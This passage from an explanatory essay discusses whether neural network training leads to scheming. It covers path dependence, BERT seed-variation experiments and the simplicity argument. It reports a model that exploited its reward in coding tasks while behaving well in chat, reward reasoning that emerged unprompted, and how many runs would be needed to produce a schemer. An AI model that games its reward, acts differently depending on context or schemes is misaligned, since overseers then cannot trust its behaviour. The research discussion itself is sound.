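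The formula also leaves out training time. Suppose a run has settled at the simple solution in the example, and every path to the complex one crosses a ridge where the average loss is 0.01 higher. A noisy version of gradient descent that samples from the Bayesian probabilities would need on the order of e^(0.01n) steps to cross it. That is about 10¹⁸ steps at n = 4,170 and 10⁴³ at n = 10,000. More data makes the complex solution more probable but also harder to reach, so the predicted solution depends on the order in which data and training time go to infinity. If there is no ridge, gradient descent can move downhill to the complex solution, and the theory may be a good guide. Real networks sometimes change solutions late in training, as in grokking, but that doesn't show that they follow the Bayesian probabilities.

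### Do repeated runs learn the same thing?

Experiments can test premise 2 of the simplicity argument by repeating a training run. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same task, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and varied only the random seed. On ordinary test examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the models on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, so models with nearly identical scores on ordinary examples had learned very different rules.

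Hubinger counts this result as evidence for high path dependence and grokking as evidence for low, and in 2022 he leaned slightly towards low. Carlsmith objects that "path dependence" covers several questions: whether the random starting weights matter, whether small changes to the training process matter, and whether it matters that training must build a model in a particular order. The BERT runs are evidence on the first question but don't settle the third. Even a hundred identical results wouldn't settle it, since every run might have built the model in the same order and missed the same simpler solution.

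More recent work on language models mostly concerns changes to the training process. Experiments by Yao and colleagues on pre-training checkpoints showed that the starting point can affect what a finite run learns, and experiments by Shang and colleagues on partial credit showed that the shape of the reward can too.

There is less evidence about motives. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that many current models never learn some forms of cheating that would have earned them more reward, because they never try them during reinforcement learning. It also describes a model from Anthropic researchers that cared about exploiting its reward in coding tasks but behaved well in chat, which doesn't fit the assumption of a single goal. By contrast, *Physics of RL* reports that reasoning about reward has emerged in practice without anyone training for it, but leaves open whether peculiarities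 of that training set-up caused it.

Repeating such a run would help to answer that, but the number of repetitions needed depends on how path-dependent training is, which is the point in dispute. A few runs would be representative if path dependence is low, but if it is high, scheming might appear in only some runs. If it appeared in 5% of them, researchers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of producing at least one schemer, and they would still have to recognise it.
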